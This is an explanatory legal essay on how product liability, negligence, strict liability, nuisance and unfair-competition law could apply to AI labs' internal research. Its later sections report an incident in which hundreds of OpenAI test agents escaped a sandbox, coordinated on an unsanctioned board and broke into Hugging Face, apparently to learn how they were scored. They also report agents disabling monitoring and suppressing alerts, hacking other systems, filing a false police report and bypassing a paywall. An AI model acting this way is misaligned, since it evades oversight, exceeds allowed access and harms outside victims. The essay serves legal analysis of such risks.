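European law will soon set a different starting point for liability. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, covers products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. Software counts as a product under the directive, so most of the argument in *Garcia* would not arise. DataGuidance notes that the directive's preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

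A company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or for free. This is similar to the American idea of distribution. Putting a product into service means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022) reproduces this definition from the original proposal, and the final text keeps it. Under the final text, a company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

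Under these provisions, a lab's own first use of a model can probably make the lab liable. Suppose a lab has its staff in Paris use an unreleased agent for research. The agent gets out through a security hole and disables a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured as a result. An American court would ask whether the lab had sold or distributed the agent. Under the directive, the patient could argue that the lab had put the agent into service, and that an agent that breaks into hospital computers lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

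No court has applied the new directive yet. The lab could argue that research is not a commercial activity, though this would be a hard argument for a company whose research exists to produce models it can sell. It could also argue that the agent was unfinished. The EU's Court of Justice gave some guidance on this second argument in 2001, when it interpreted the old law in the case of Henning Veedfald, a Danish patient. A hospital had ruined a kidney meant for him by flushing it with a defective fluid from a public hospital's pharmacy. Nobody had sold the fluid, but the court held that using it to prepare the kidney was enough for liability. It added that the law did not cover products that someone else had removed from the manufacturing process, or uses that the producer did not intend, such as use before manufacture was complete.

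If courts read the new directive the same way, a lab would not be liable under it for weights stolen before the lab had used the model. The directive might also not cover a model that escaped halfway through training. An agent that had done research for the lab every day for a month would be much more like the hospital's fluid.

Under the directive, the first use must also take place in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their research in the United States. If the staff who used the agent had all been in San Francisco, the French patient could not say that the lab had put it into service in the EU.

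The directive also restricts who can claim and for what. Only natural persons, not companies or other organizations, can claim, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. The patient could claim for her injury, and a family could claim if the agent destroyed its photographs. The hospital could not recover the cost of repairing its systems, and neither could a software company whose servers the agent had broken into, although other companies are among the most likely victims of an escaped agent.

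These businesses must rely on each country's ordinary tort law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. It would have kept the requirement of fault but allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

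### The AI LEAD Act

In the United States, Congress could settle by statute the dispute over whether software is a product. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Their bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. Injured people, the US attorney general and the states could all sue. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable in some circumstances, for example if it substantially modified the system.

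The bill would help plaintiffs like Megan Garcia most, because a company could no longer get a case dismissed by calling its chatbot a service. It would affect internal research less, because a model used only inside a lab has not been sold or distributed, even if the law calls it a product. The bill was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan wrote about it in 2026, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

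## What negligence and strict liability cover before release

Ordinary negligence already covers a lab's internal work, so an injured person can sue without showing that the lab sold anything. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, does not require a sale either, but a court or legislature would first have to decide that AI research belongs in that category.

### An unreleased model that talks to strangers

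Ramakrishnan's unreleased sales agent told a man that his delusions about his brother were true, and the man attacked his brother. The brother has no product liability claim, but his negligence claim looks sound, since the lab could hardly argue that this risk of physical injury was unforeseeable. A bank acting for the estate of a woman whose son killed her has already sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the son's delusions about her. The brother would argue that a careful lab would have tested how its model responds to people who seem psychotic before letting it post on message boards.

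The lab might answer that an adult chose to commit a crime. Courts sometimes excuse businesses on this ground. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers have driver's licenses. But a crime does not excuse the defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The brother's whole complaint is that the lab ignored a risk of violence.

Negligence also covers internal models that never interact with outsiders. Suppose a lab uses one model to watch its public chatbots for misuse, and the monitor misses a user planning a cyberattack on a power grid. In a product liability case, the court might have to decide whether the monitor is part of the product the lab sold, and the answer could depend on how the lab connected its systems. Ramakrishnan points out that a court hearing a negligence claim can skip this question and consider whether the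 lab took reasonable care.

### Stolen weights and the anthrax case

The theft of a dangerous model has a close precedent. Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida, died in October 2001 after inhaling mailed anthrax. His widow sued the federal government and a private research institute, claiming the anthrax came from a laboratory that had guarded it poorly. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty of reasonable care to keep unauthorized people from getting it, even though the laboratory had sold nothing and Stevens had no connection to it. The court did not decide whether anyone had been careless, and the government settled for $2.5 million in 2011.

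A lab that stores the weights of a dangerous model is in a similar position. Unlike anthrax, weights do nothing until someone runs them, but the lab may have publicly reported what the model can do. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A company that has published such a finding could hardly argue that a biological attack using a stolen copy of the model was unforeseeable.

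The victims would still have to show that the lab's security was poor. North Carolina's Supreme Court said in 2013 that possessing a legal but dangerous thing does not make the owner automatically liable when someone takes it and commits a crime with it. The comparison with anthrax is also weaker for a model whose main skill is improving training code. A thief could use that model to catch up with the lab, but if the thief's own model injured someone three years later, the victim would struggle to trace the injury to the lab's poor security.

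### Losses that negligence law leaves out

Negligence law was built for harms like the brother's injuries and Stevens's death. People who lose only money have much weaker claims. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly certified a company's books, and a lender that relied on the certification lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, rejected the lender's negligence claim because the lender had no special relationship with the accountants. Courts worry that one careless statement can cause unlimited losses to an unlimited number of strangers.

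Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market. A listener buys stock on its advice and loses money, but the trader owes him nothing. Ramakrishnan argues that current law treats the careless developer of an AI model that defrauds people the same way as the trader, although most people would consider the two cases very different.

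Someone who is injured or whose property is damaged can also claim for the money they lose as a result. If an escaped agent wrecks a factory's machines, the factory can claim for the machines and for the production it lost while they were out of order. Its customers usually cannot claim for the money they lost waiting for parts.

This limit matters a good deal for internal deployment. If a lab had its models trade on the financial markets and they carelessly set off a crash, other investors would lose only money. They might have a claim under securities law, but probably not in negligence. Ramakrishnan also imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database. It breaks and deletes nothing, but the company spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He concludes that existing tort law offers no redress. He cites a 2003 case in which California's Supreme Court refused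 to let Intel stop a former employee's mass emails because they had not harmed its computers. Research agents constantly write and run code, so they seem more likely to cause this kind of intrusion by accident than to wreck a factory.

To fill the gap, Ramakrishnan would have courts recognize a new duty. Developers would have to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them, such as fraud. A general duty to avoid causing financial loss would be far too broad. Even a duty not to enable fraud would expose a programming teacher to a lawsuit whenever a former pupil committed fraud. Ramakrishnan finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which let a charitable foundation sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded the foundation. The foundation had lost only money,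 but the bank allegedly had reason to suspect the employee. A lab arguably has a closer connection to its agent than a bank has to its employee, since the lab made the agent.

Courts would have to adapt this duty for internal research, because he words it mostly in terms of release. That step seems small, since a stranger whom an agent defrauds suffers the same harm whether the agent escaped or was released.

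Some scholars would instead treat AI agents like employees, whose employers pay for the torts they commit at work even if the employer was careful. This would cover fraud without a new duty. But employers are generally not liable for what employees do on an independent course of conduct, which might well describe a research agent that was supposed to speed up a training program and broke into another company. Ramakrishnan objects more generally that courts would examine whether the model behaved reasonably, when the important issue is whether the company did.

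### Proof of carelessness and its effects

Even a plaintiff with a physical injury such as a broken bone has to prove what the lab did wrong. Once a lawsuit gets past its early stages, the plaintiff can make the company hand over documents and can question its staff. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, therefore goes too far when it calls proving fault an "impossible burden" on the grounds that the choices about design, training and safety are known only inside a few labs. Plaintiffs have learned a fair amount even before they could demand documents. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week before it released a model. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

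A public release has a launch date and many witnesses, while an agent's change to a training process may leave only a log that nobody has read. Plaintiffs also need experts to explain such records to a jury, and Ramakrishnan expects them to have trouble finding any. Many independent specialists used to work at the labs, and some may still own shares. Outside testers depend on the labs' goodwill for access to the labs' models.

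An injured person must also show that the lab's carelessness caused the injury, and automated research makes this harder. Suppose a lab lets its agents change training code without human review. A careful lab would have had people check 30% of the changes, and they would have caught 90% of the flaws in those changes, or 27% of all flaws. A woman injured by a flawed model can prove that the lab was careless, but there was a 73% chance that proper review would have missed the flaw that injured her. Under the ordinary standard she loses, as does everyone else in her position, and the lab pays nothing for skipping the review.

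Weil has made a similar argument about safety tests. AI models are so opaque, he says, that victims will struggle to show that a missing test would have prevented a particular malfunction, and he considers this a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have dealt with such problems before. Judge Calabresi's reasoning in *Zuchowicz* would let a jury find for the woman, since the risk of letting flaws through is what makes unreviewed changes careless. Likewise, when a manufacturer fails to warn about a danger, many courts presume that the customer would have heeded a warning. In 1980 California's Supreme Court let women sue over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, without identifying which company had made the pills. The manufacturers could be liable in proportion to their shares of the market.

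Under these cases, a sympathetic court could help the woman but would not have to. A lab's lawyers will allow for that uncertainty when they estimate what the lab's carelessness might cost.

### The malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan proposes a rule to make carelessness easier to prove. A plaintiff who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be entitled to put her case to a jury. The jury could find the developer careless without expert testimony or internal documents, but it would not have to, and the developer could still show that it had taken reasonable care. He also mentions a stronger version in which the developer would lose unless it proved this.

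The idea extends the principle of res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." In the classic English case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He could not say who had dropped it or how, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows unless someone has been careless. Many American states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

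Courts would need to decide what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests several possible definitions:

- The model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person had done it.
- It violated a clear safety expectation that its users or other people held.
- It acted against the developer's own specific intentions for it.

All three would cover a research agent that breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to. Its victims could reach a jury without first finding out which engineer misconfigured the network. One traditional version of res ipsa also requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever hurt her. He thinks this version is of little use for AI in general, but it would often be easy to satisfy for an internal agent, because only the lab was running it.

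The rule would do less for other victims of internal research. It would not help people attacked by a thief using a stolen model, since a model that follows the thief's instructions may be working exactly as designed. It would help the woman with the two medicines more, since one of the clearest expectations a user could have is that a reported search actually happened. But she would still have to prove causation, because the rule only makes carelessness easier to prove.

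The rule, which is still only a proposal, also has a drawback. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff's lawyers have to search the company's records, and what they find can embarrass the company or alert regulators. If strange behavior is enough to get to a jury, they have less reason to search. Ramakrishnan takes this seriously but thinks it unfair to make a probably deserving plaintiff spend more for the public's benefit. He also expects lawyers to keep searching, because proof of especially bad conduct can bring punitive damages. That seems right, at least for injuries serious enough to make a long investigation worthwhile.

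### Whether automated research is abnormally dangerous

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law holds people strictly liable for both. If courts treated AI research the same way, a victim would have to prove only that the research had caused the injury.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities suits internal work better than released models in one respect. Courts have generally refused to apply it to companies that only sell dangerous things, such as guns, because the danger comes from how people use them. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious obstacle to applying it to AI developers. But a lab that runs its own research agents is more like a company that uses dynamite than one that sells it.

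The American Law Institute's second Restatement of tort law, from 1977, lists six factors for courts to weigh. Two describe the danger itself, namely a high degree of risk to people or property and a likelihood that any harm will be great. The possible harm from automated research is great. A plaintiff could quote the 2023 statement, signed by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that compared AI's extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The degree of risk is harder to establish. Participants in the Georgetown workshop could not agree on how far automated research would go, and a judge would hear the same disagreement from expert witnesses.

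In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) makes a narrower case based on cybersecurity. He argues that advanced AI creates "some degree of risk" to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. That is a weaker claim than a high degree of risk. He also concedes that courts have traditionally applied the ultrahazardous-activity doctrine to physical injury and property damage rather than financial loss or stolen data. Strict liability would therefore still leave financial losses uncovered unless courts extended it or a legislature wrote a broader rule.

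The third factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the shipper of a toxic chemical that had leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. Careful maintenance would have prevented the leak, so ordinary negligence law was enough. A lab would likewise argue that careful containment reliably prevents escapes, but that argument could hurt it later, because an escape would then suggest that the lab was careless. Weil considers AI safety an unsolved technical problem, in which case even the best available precautions may fail.

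Fourth, courts consider whether the activity is common. Very few companies can afford to train frontier models, and fewer use large numbers of agents to do it. But many ordinary businesses have AI agents write code, so much would depend on how the judge described the activity. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to more developers, including foreign ones. This part of the argument becomes weaker as more companies automate their research, even if the danger is growing.

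The fifth factor, whether the activity suits its location, makes sense for explosives in a city but not for an agent that could reach computers on another continent. The nearest equivalent might be whether the lab connected its agents to the internet. The last factor is whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community. A lab would point to medical research and better cyberdefenses, while a plaintiff would reply that the lab could pursue both with fewer agents or at a slower pace. A judge would probably struggle to settle that dispute with much confidence.

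A newer Restatement, from 2010, keeps only the core of this test. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. On present evidence, most courts would probably find that a plaintiff had not proved that automated research creates such a risk. A single well-documented case in which a system escaped careful containment and people were hurt could change that.

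Legislatures could declare frontier AI abnormally dangerous by statute, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill would. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line well between AI that is abnormally dangerous and AI that is not. He says a model that can attack infrastructure by itself may be abnormally dangerous, but it is unclear how to treat one that can only find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Automated research tasks also range widely, from correcting a typing error to rewriting how a lab rewards its next model. A statute could avoid sorting these tasks by covering all of a large developer's work, but it would then cover tasks as minor as correcting a typing error.

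### Weil and Ramakrishnan on the choice to run agents at all

Weil's main argument for strict liability is that negligence cases focus on precautions. If he ran someone over in his SUV, the court would consider questions such as whether he was speeding, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Likewise, he expects a lab that did all the standard safety work to escape liability, even if its engineers knew the work was not good enough. His 2026 manuscript *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, also argues that negligence law "has no purchase" when a model does something that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot name a precaution the lab should have taken.

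Ramakrishnan thinks this misdescribes the law. One of his examples is *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which concerned a woman who died of a lung disease after taking the diet drug Redux. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The only careful choice is then not to sell it. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball on the road outside a cricket ground. Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all."

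He adds that jury instructions describe broadly what a reasonably careful person would do and don't mention the economists' distinction between doing something carelessly and doing too much of it. A lab that told jurors it had released a dangerous model because it could not make the model safer would risk punitive damages. He has found no AI developer that has tried this defense.

So negligence law can reach the decision to do something at all, and Weil's claim is too sweeping. But these cases would not help a plaintiff much if her only complaint was that a lab had used research agents. Wyeth had sold a drug for a particular purpose, so a court could weigh its known harms against its benefits to patients. Nobody has comparable figures for research agents. And Stone lost her case because balls had left the ground only about six times in thirty years. A judge might also leave so broad a choice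 to the legislature, as judges sometimes do when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent. The lab would also point out that its competitors all use research agents. This would not be a complete defense, but it would make it harder to argue that no careful company would use them.

In most cases the dispute will not matter, because the plaintiff will find a precaution the lab skipped. If an agent escapes through a security hole, for example, she will argue that the lab should have closed it. Weil's argument matters when a lab did everything experts recommended and an agent escaped anyway. After a disaster, a jury might well find against a lab that knew about the remaining danger and carried on, as Ramakrishnan expects. After a smaller accident, a lab with extensive records of safety tests would have a good chance of winning.

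Weil has a stronger argument about how much research a lab does. Suppose every extra 1,000 days of agent work carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage, even with good safeguards. The expected damage is $100,000. Suppose also that the least promising 1,000 days on the lab's list are worth $60,000 to it after costs. The lab would not run them if it expected to pay for all the damage it caused, but it would if it expected to pay only for carelessness, because its safeguards are good. A court could find that the lab should have had better containment, but would have no sensible way to decide that 9,000 days were reasonable and 10,000 were not. Ramakrishnan accepts a similar point about driving. Few judges would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer route because it was prettier.

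His best reply is that the lab's profit doesn't include what other people gain. If the extra 1,000 days would also produce $70,000 of benefits that the lab cannot charge for, they are worth $130,000 in total, and strict liability would have stopped research worth doing. Weil would have governments subsidize such benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts that this can work, because a general subsidy would not stop a developer from disabling a particular useful ability that might get it sued. This objection is strong for a released chatbot that answers medical questions, but weaker for the amount of research a lab does. Governments can support research more directly, as the United States already does with a tax credit for research spending.

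Strict liability could also give a lab even less reason to keep records, such as detailed logs, that would help victims prove one of its agents had injured them. In a negligence case, a jury might treat missing logs as a sign of carelessness. Under strict liability, the lab's care would no longer decide whether it had to pay, so it would have less to lose by keeping no logs. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about open-weight releases, which leave fewer traces than a model run on the developer's own servers. A legislature that made labs strictly liable for their research agents would probably also need to require them to keep logs.

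## The Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits over internal testing

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents ran on unreleased models, so this was a rare case in which internal research harmed an outsider who could sue.

Hugging Face's chief executive said he did not want to sue, but a legal nonprofit, a coalition of advocacy groups and the state of California sued. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change how it does research, and the coalition wants a court to stop the leading labs from going further.

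### What happened in July

OpenAI had put the agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. METR, which investigated the attack independently, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

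The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026). *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-written summary of the complaint, adds that the agents used the message board between July 9 and July 16 and that Hugging Face's whole security team spent two weeks on the cleanup.

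OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. On July 21 it announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. California's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

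OpenAI acknowledges the break-in, but much of California's account of the company's conduct is still an allegation. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. He also alleges that OpenAI builds safeguards into the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out during training and experiments. If he is right, the models inside the lab were less restrained than the ones customers use, as Stix and colleagues had feared.

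Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed, lists several other incidents that happened or came to light later. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government healthcare database. One of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and Anthropic's Claude got around a paywall to reach vote count data from the state of Georgia.

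Hugging Face had a much better case than several of the other victims, who would have little to sue over. A failed attempt on a library may cause it no loss. The police lost some time, but American courts mostly refuse to let governments bill wrongdoers for ordinary public services. Georgia may have lost no more than the price of access.

### The claims Hugging Face had

Negligence is the obvious claim. A company that tests agents with hacking skills can foresee that an escaped one will hack somebody, and the days OpenAI took to find out would help prove carelessness. But Hugging Face's clearest loss was its security team's time, and negligence law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 against businesses near Los Angeles that lost income when a huge gas leak drove their customers out of the neighborhood. Hugging Face would have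 a stronger claim if the agents had altered or deleted files, because it could then argue that they had damaged its property and add the cost of the cleanup.

Hacking statutes largely avoid this problem. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a computer sue anyone who knowingly gets into it without permission, and the owner can recover the cost of checking whether the intruder changed anything. The main federal hacking law also covers the cost of responding to an intrusion if that cost reaches $5,000 within a year.

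Carelessness does not violate either law, however, because the federal law covers intentional access and the California law covers knowing access. It is hard to see how OpenAI knowingly entered servers if it first heard of the attack from their owner. Another California law, in force since January 2026, helps a plaintiff somewhat. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that a company that developed or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore cannot simply blame its agents. But to show that OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, Hugging Face would still have to persuade a court to attribute the agents' knowledge to the company, as courts often do with employees' knowledge, or show that staff had seen the warning signs and chosen not to look further.

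Even a complete victory might not be worth much. If the security team had 20 members who each cost $300,000 a year, two weeks of their time cost about $230,000. Punitive damages could add to that if OpenAI had consciously disregarded the danger, but the US Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. With punitive damages of nine times the loss, the total would be about $2.3 million.

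Hugging Face's chief executive asked for far more than that. He wanted $100 million worth of computing power and complete traces of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by July 27, when Constantin (2026) wrote *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Given the figures above, the threat of a lawsuit would not have given OpenAI much reason to agree. Protecting its reputation and getting along with other companies in the industry were better reasons.

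Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI labs use, reportedly struck a deal to buy Hugging Face in September. A company normally keeps its legal claims when someone buys its shares, so the purchase alone would not end the case. If a buyer takes only a company's assets, the contract determines who gets the claims. Hugging Face would have two years to sue under the federal hacking law and three under California's. But Nvidia would control the decision, and because it has invested in OpenAI and sells chips to it, a lawsuit for a couple of million dollars seems unlikely. Nvidia could instead use the claim as leverage in negotiations or give it up as part of a larger agreement.

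This weakens the deterrent effect of even a good claim. A lab estimating its expected liability will consider that its most likely victims are other technology companies, which may prefer a business deal to a trial. Claims that do not depend on the victim choosing to pursue them therefore matter more.

### California's public nuisance claim

Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On November 16 California sued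 OpenAI over the attack, apparently the first state to do so, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

California's suit contains no claim for negligence or product liability, which makes sense because the agents had not injured the state and OpenAI had not sold the models. Florida's June 2026 suit over ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released, has two negligence counts, two product liability counts and one public nuisance count, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Barmann (2026) reported in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that Bonta compared OpenAI's models to a car or a toy at his press conference. But Bonta also said that companies should not "build or test" dangerous things without safeguards, and product liability does not cover testing.

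A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the right to use a road. Under California's Civil Code, it has to affect a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The courts also require the interference to be substantial and its harm to outweigh the usefulness of its cause. A public official can sue to end a nuisance on behalf of everyone affected, without showing that the state has lost anything. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have suffered a special injury of their own. Hugging Face could probably meet that test, but someone who merely worries about escaped agents could not.

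Public nuisance law comes closer than the rest of tort law to acting on risk alone. Storing explosives in the middle of a city is a textbook public nuisance, and officials can act before anything explodes. In 2017 a California appeals court applied similar reasoning to a product. It held three companies responsible for lead paint inside older homes because they had promoted the paint decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. The court ordered them to pay for finding and removing hazards, so the money could protect children who had not yet been poisoned. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

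Among other defenses, OpenAI could argue that no public right is at stake, because each company has its own right to keep intruders out of its computers, and many private rights do not add up to a public one. Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view of public rights in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. California's lead paint decision took a broader view. The paint was inside private homes, but the court treated housing as a resource that the whole community depends on. Bonta can say the same of the internet, and his argument seems at least as strong, since an insecure network endangers everyone connected to it, while lead paint in a home endangers one household.

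Bonta will have more trouble distinguishing an actual danger from the fear of one. In 1994 a California appeals court rejected a nuisance suit by business owners who worried that fuel tanks at a nearby airport would explode. The court held that fear of a future accident did not interfere with their use of their land, and that they lacked the special injury they needed to sue over a public nuisance. The state does not need a special injury, and it can point to an actual attack, but it still has to show that the public is suffering an interference now. Bonta's answer is that people should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. On this theory, the harm is the money that hospitals, businesses and governments spend defending themselves against the next escape. Negligence law gives nobody a claim for such costs, so accepting the argument would extend liability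 well beyond the break-in.

The state may also have to prove what OpenAI knew. The lead paint companies were liable because they had known about the danger. Bonta's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the warning signs leaves open whether it knew. If staff saw agents escaping but carried on anyway, the comparison with lead paint is a good one. If nobody was reading the logs, OpenAI looks careless, and the state would have to rely on OpenAI's general knowledge that such models can hack and do not always follow instructions.

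The balance between harm and usefulness favors the state more. Bonta accepts that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs but objects to testing without adequate containment. A judge could therefore mostly avoid deciding whether the research itself is worth its risks, which was the hardest question in Weil's case for strict liability.

### The 80 incidents

OpenAI could also say that there is nothing left to stop, because the attack is over and it has fixed the problem. The state's main answer is that OpenAI told the California Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Hetzscholdt, OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit.

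A loss of control might involve an agent getting onto the internet and reading a news page, or one breaking into a hospital, so 80 losses of control need not mean 80 outside victims. The number still helps the state because it suggests a continuing practice. It would also make it hard for OpenAI to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable, at least if many of the incidents happened before it.

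OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He said it would continue to cooperate with the attorney general. But Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and heavily edited records, as Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

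OpenAI would have a weak defense if it argued that other labs have the same problem, because courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. But other labs' practices could affect what a judge orders. Johnson reports that evaluators including METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. If a judge ordered OpenAI to have people monitor its tests, that might slow OpenAI down while its competitors carried on as before. A judge who worried about this might limit the order to precautions that other labs already take, which would do little to raise the industry's standards.

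### What OpenAI told the public

California's other claim uses its Unfair Competition Law, which protects consumers as well as competitors. The law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law, including the hacking statutes. It is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the state cannot identify anyone who was deceived. Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair, but many weigh its harm against its usefulness. The law lets the attorney general and certain other officials sue without showing a loss.

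The California Attorney General says that OpenAI assured users it tested its models in secure sandboxes under robust monitoring, but broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This claim could apply even to research that never leaves the lab, because a promise of constant oversight is false if nobody is watching, whether or not a model escapes. OpenAI will probably reply that some of its statements were too general to mislead anyone. Courts do excuse vague boasts, and "we take safety seriously" is probably one. But a statement that a company monitors every test is a factual claim that a court can check.

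The weakness of this approach is that it punishes a company for what it said. A lab that took the same risks but made no promises would have deceived nobody, and the state would have to argue instead that its conduct was "unlawful" or "unfair".

The penalties, which are capped at $2,500 per violation, also depend on the statements. OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but the total could be far larger if it counted each customer who saw a misleading statement. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. So the state has a financial reason to concentrate on OpenAI's marketing, even though the danger came from its research.

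Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its risky practices. Private plaintiffs generally cannot get that under the Unfair Competition Law, but California has let its attorney general seek it since 2024. It is unclear what would count as the profits of an experiment. OpenAI had not sold access to the models that attacked Hugging Face, so the state would need to show how the tests contributed to a product that made money. When research is automated and one model helps build the next, that could be as hard as tracing an injury back through the same models.

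A court order to change the research could matter more than the money. To get one, the state has to show that the problem is likely to recur. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents deployed inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its finding a month later that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI published both voluntarily, or at least before any court required it to. If they become the main evidence for an order against the company, other labs may publish less.

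California gives a defendant 30 days to respond after being served with a complaint, so OpenAI's first response would normally be due in mid-December at the earliest. If OpenAI then asks the judge to dismiss the case and the judge refuses, that would not mean OpenAI had done anything wrong, just as the *Garcia* ruling did not establish that Character.AI's app was defective.

### Private groups that want to halt frontier AI

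Four days before California sued, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked the same court to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies, relying entirely on the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI's complaint that California had singled it out would not work against these groups, because they sued its competitors too. OpenAI's statement that every major lab faces the same problem supports part of their case.

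The four groups, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, treat the break-in as an early sign of something much worse. They argue that the companies do not understand their systems, cannot reliably control them, and admit both. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper that discussed harms that could permanently destroy humanity. They also argue that AI may soon improve itself without human help, which would make automated research the most dangerous work.

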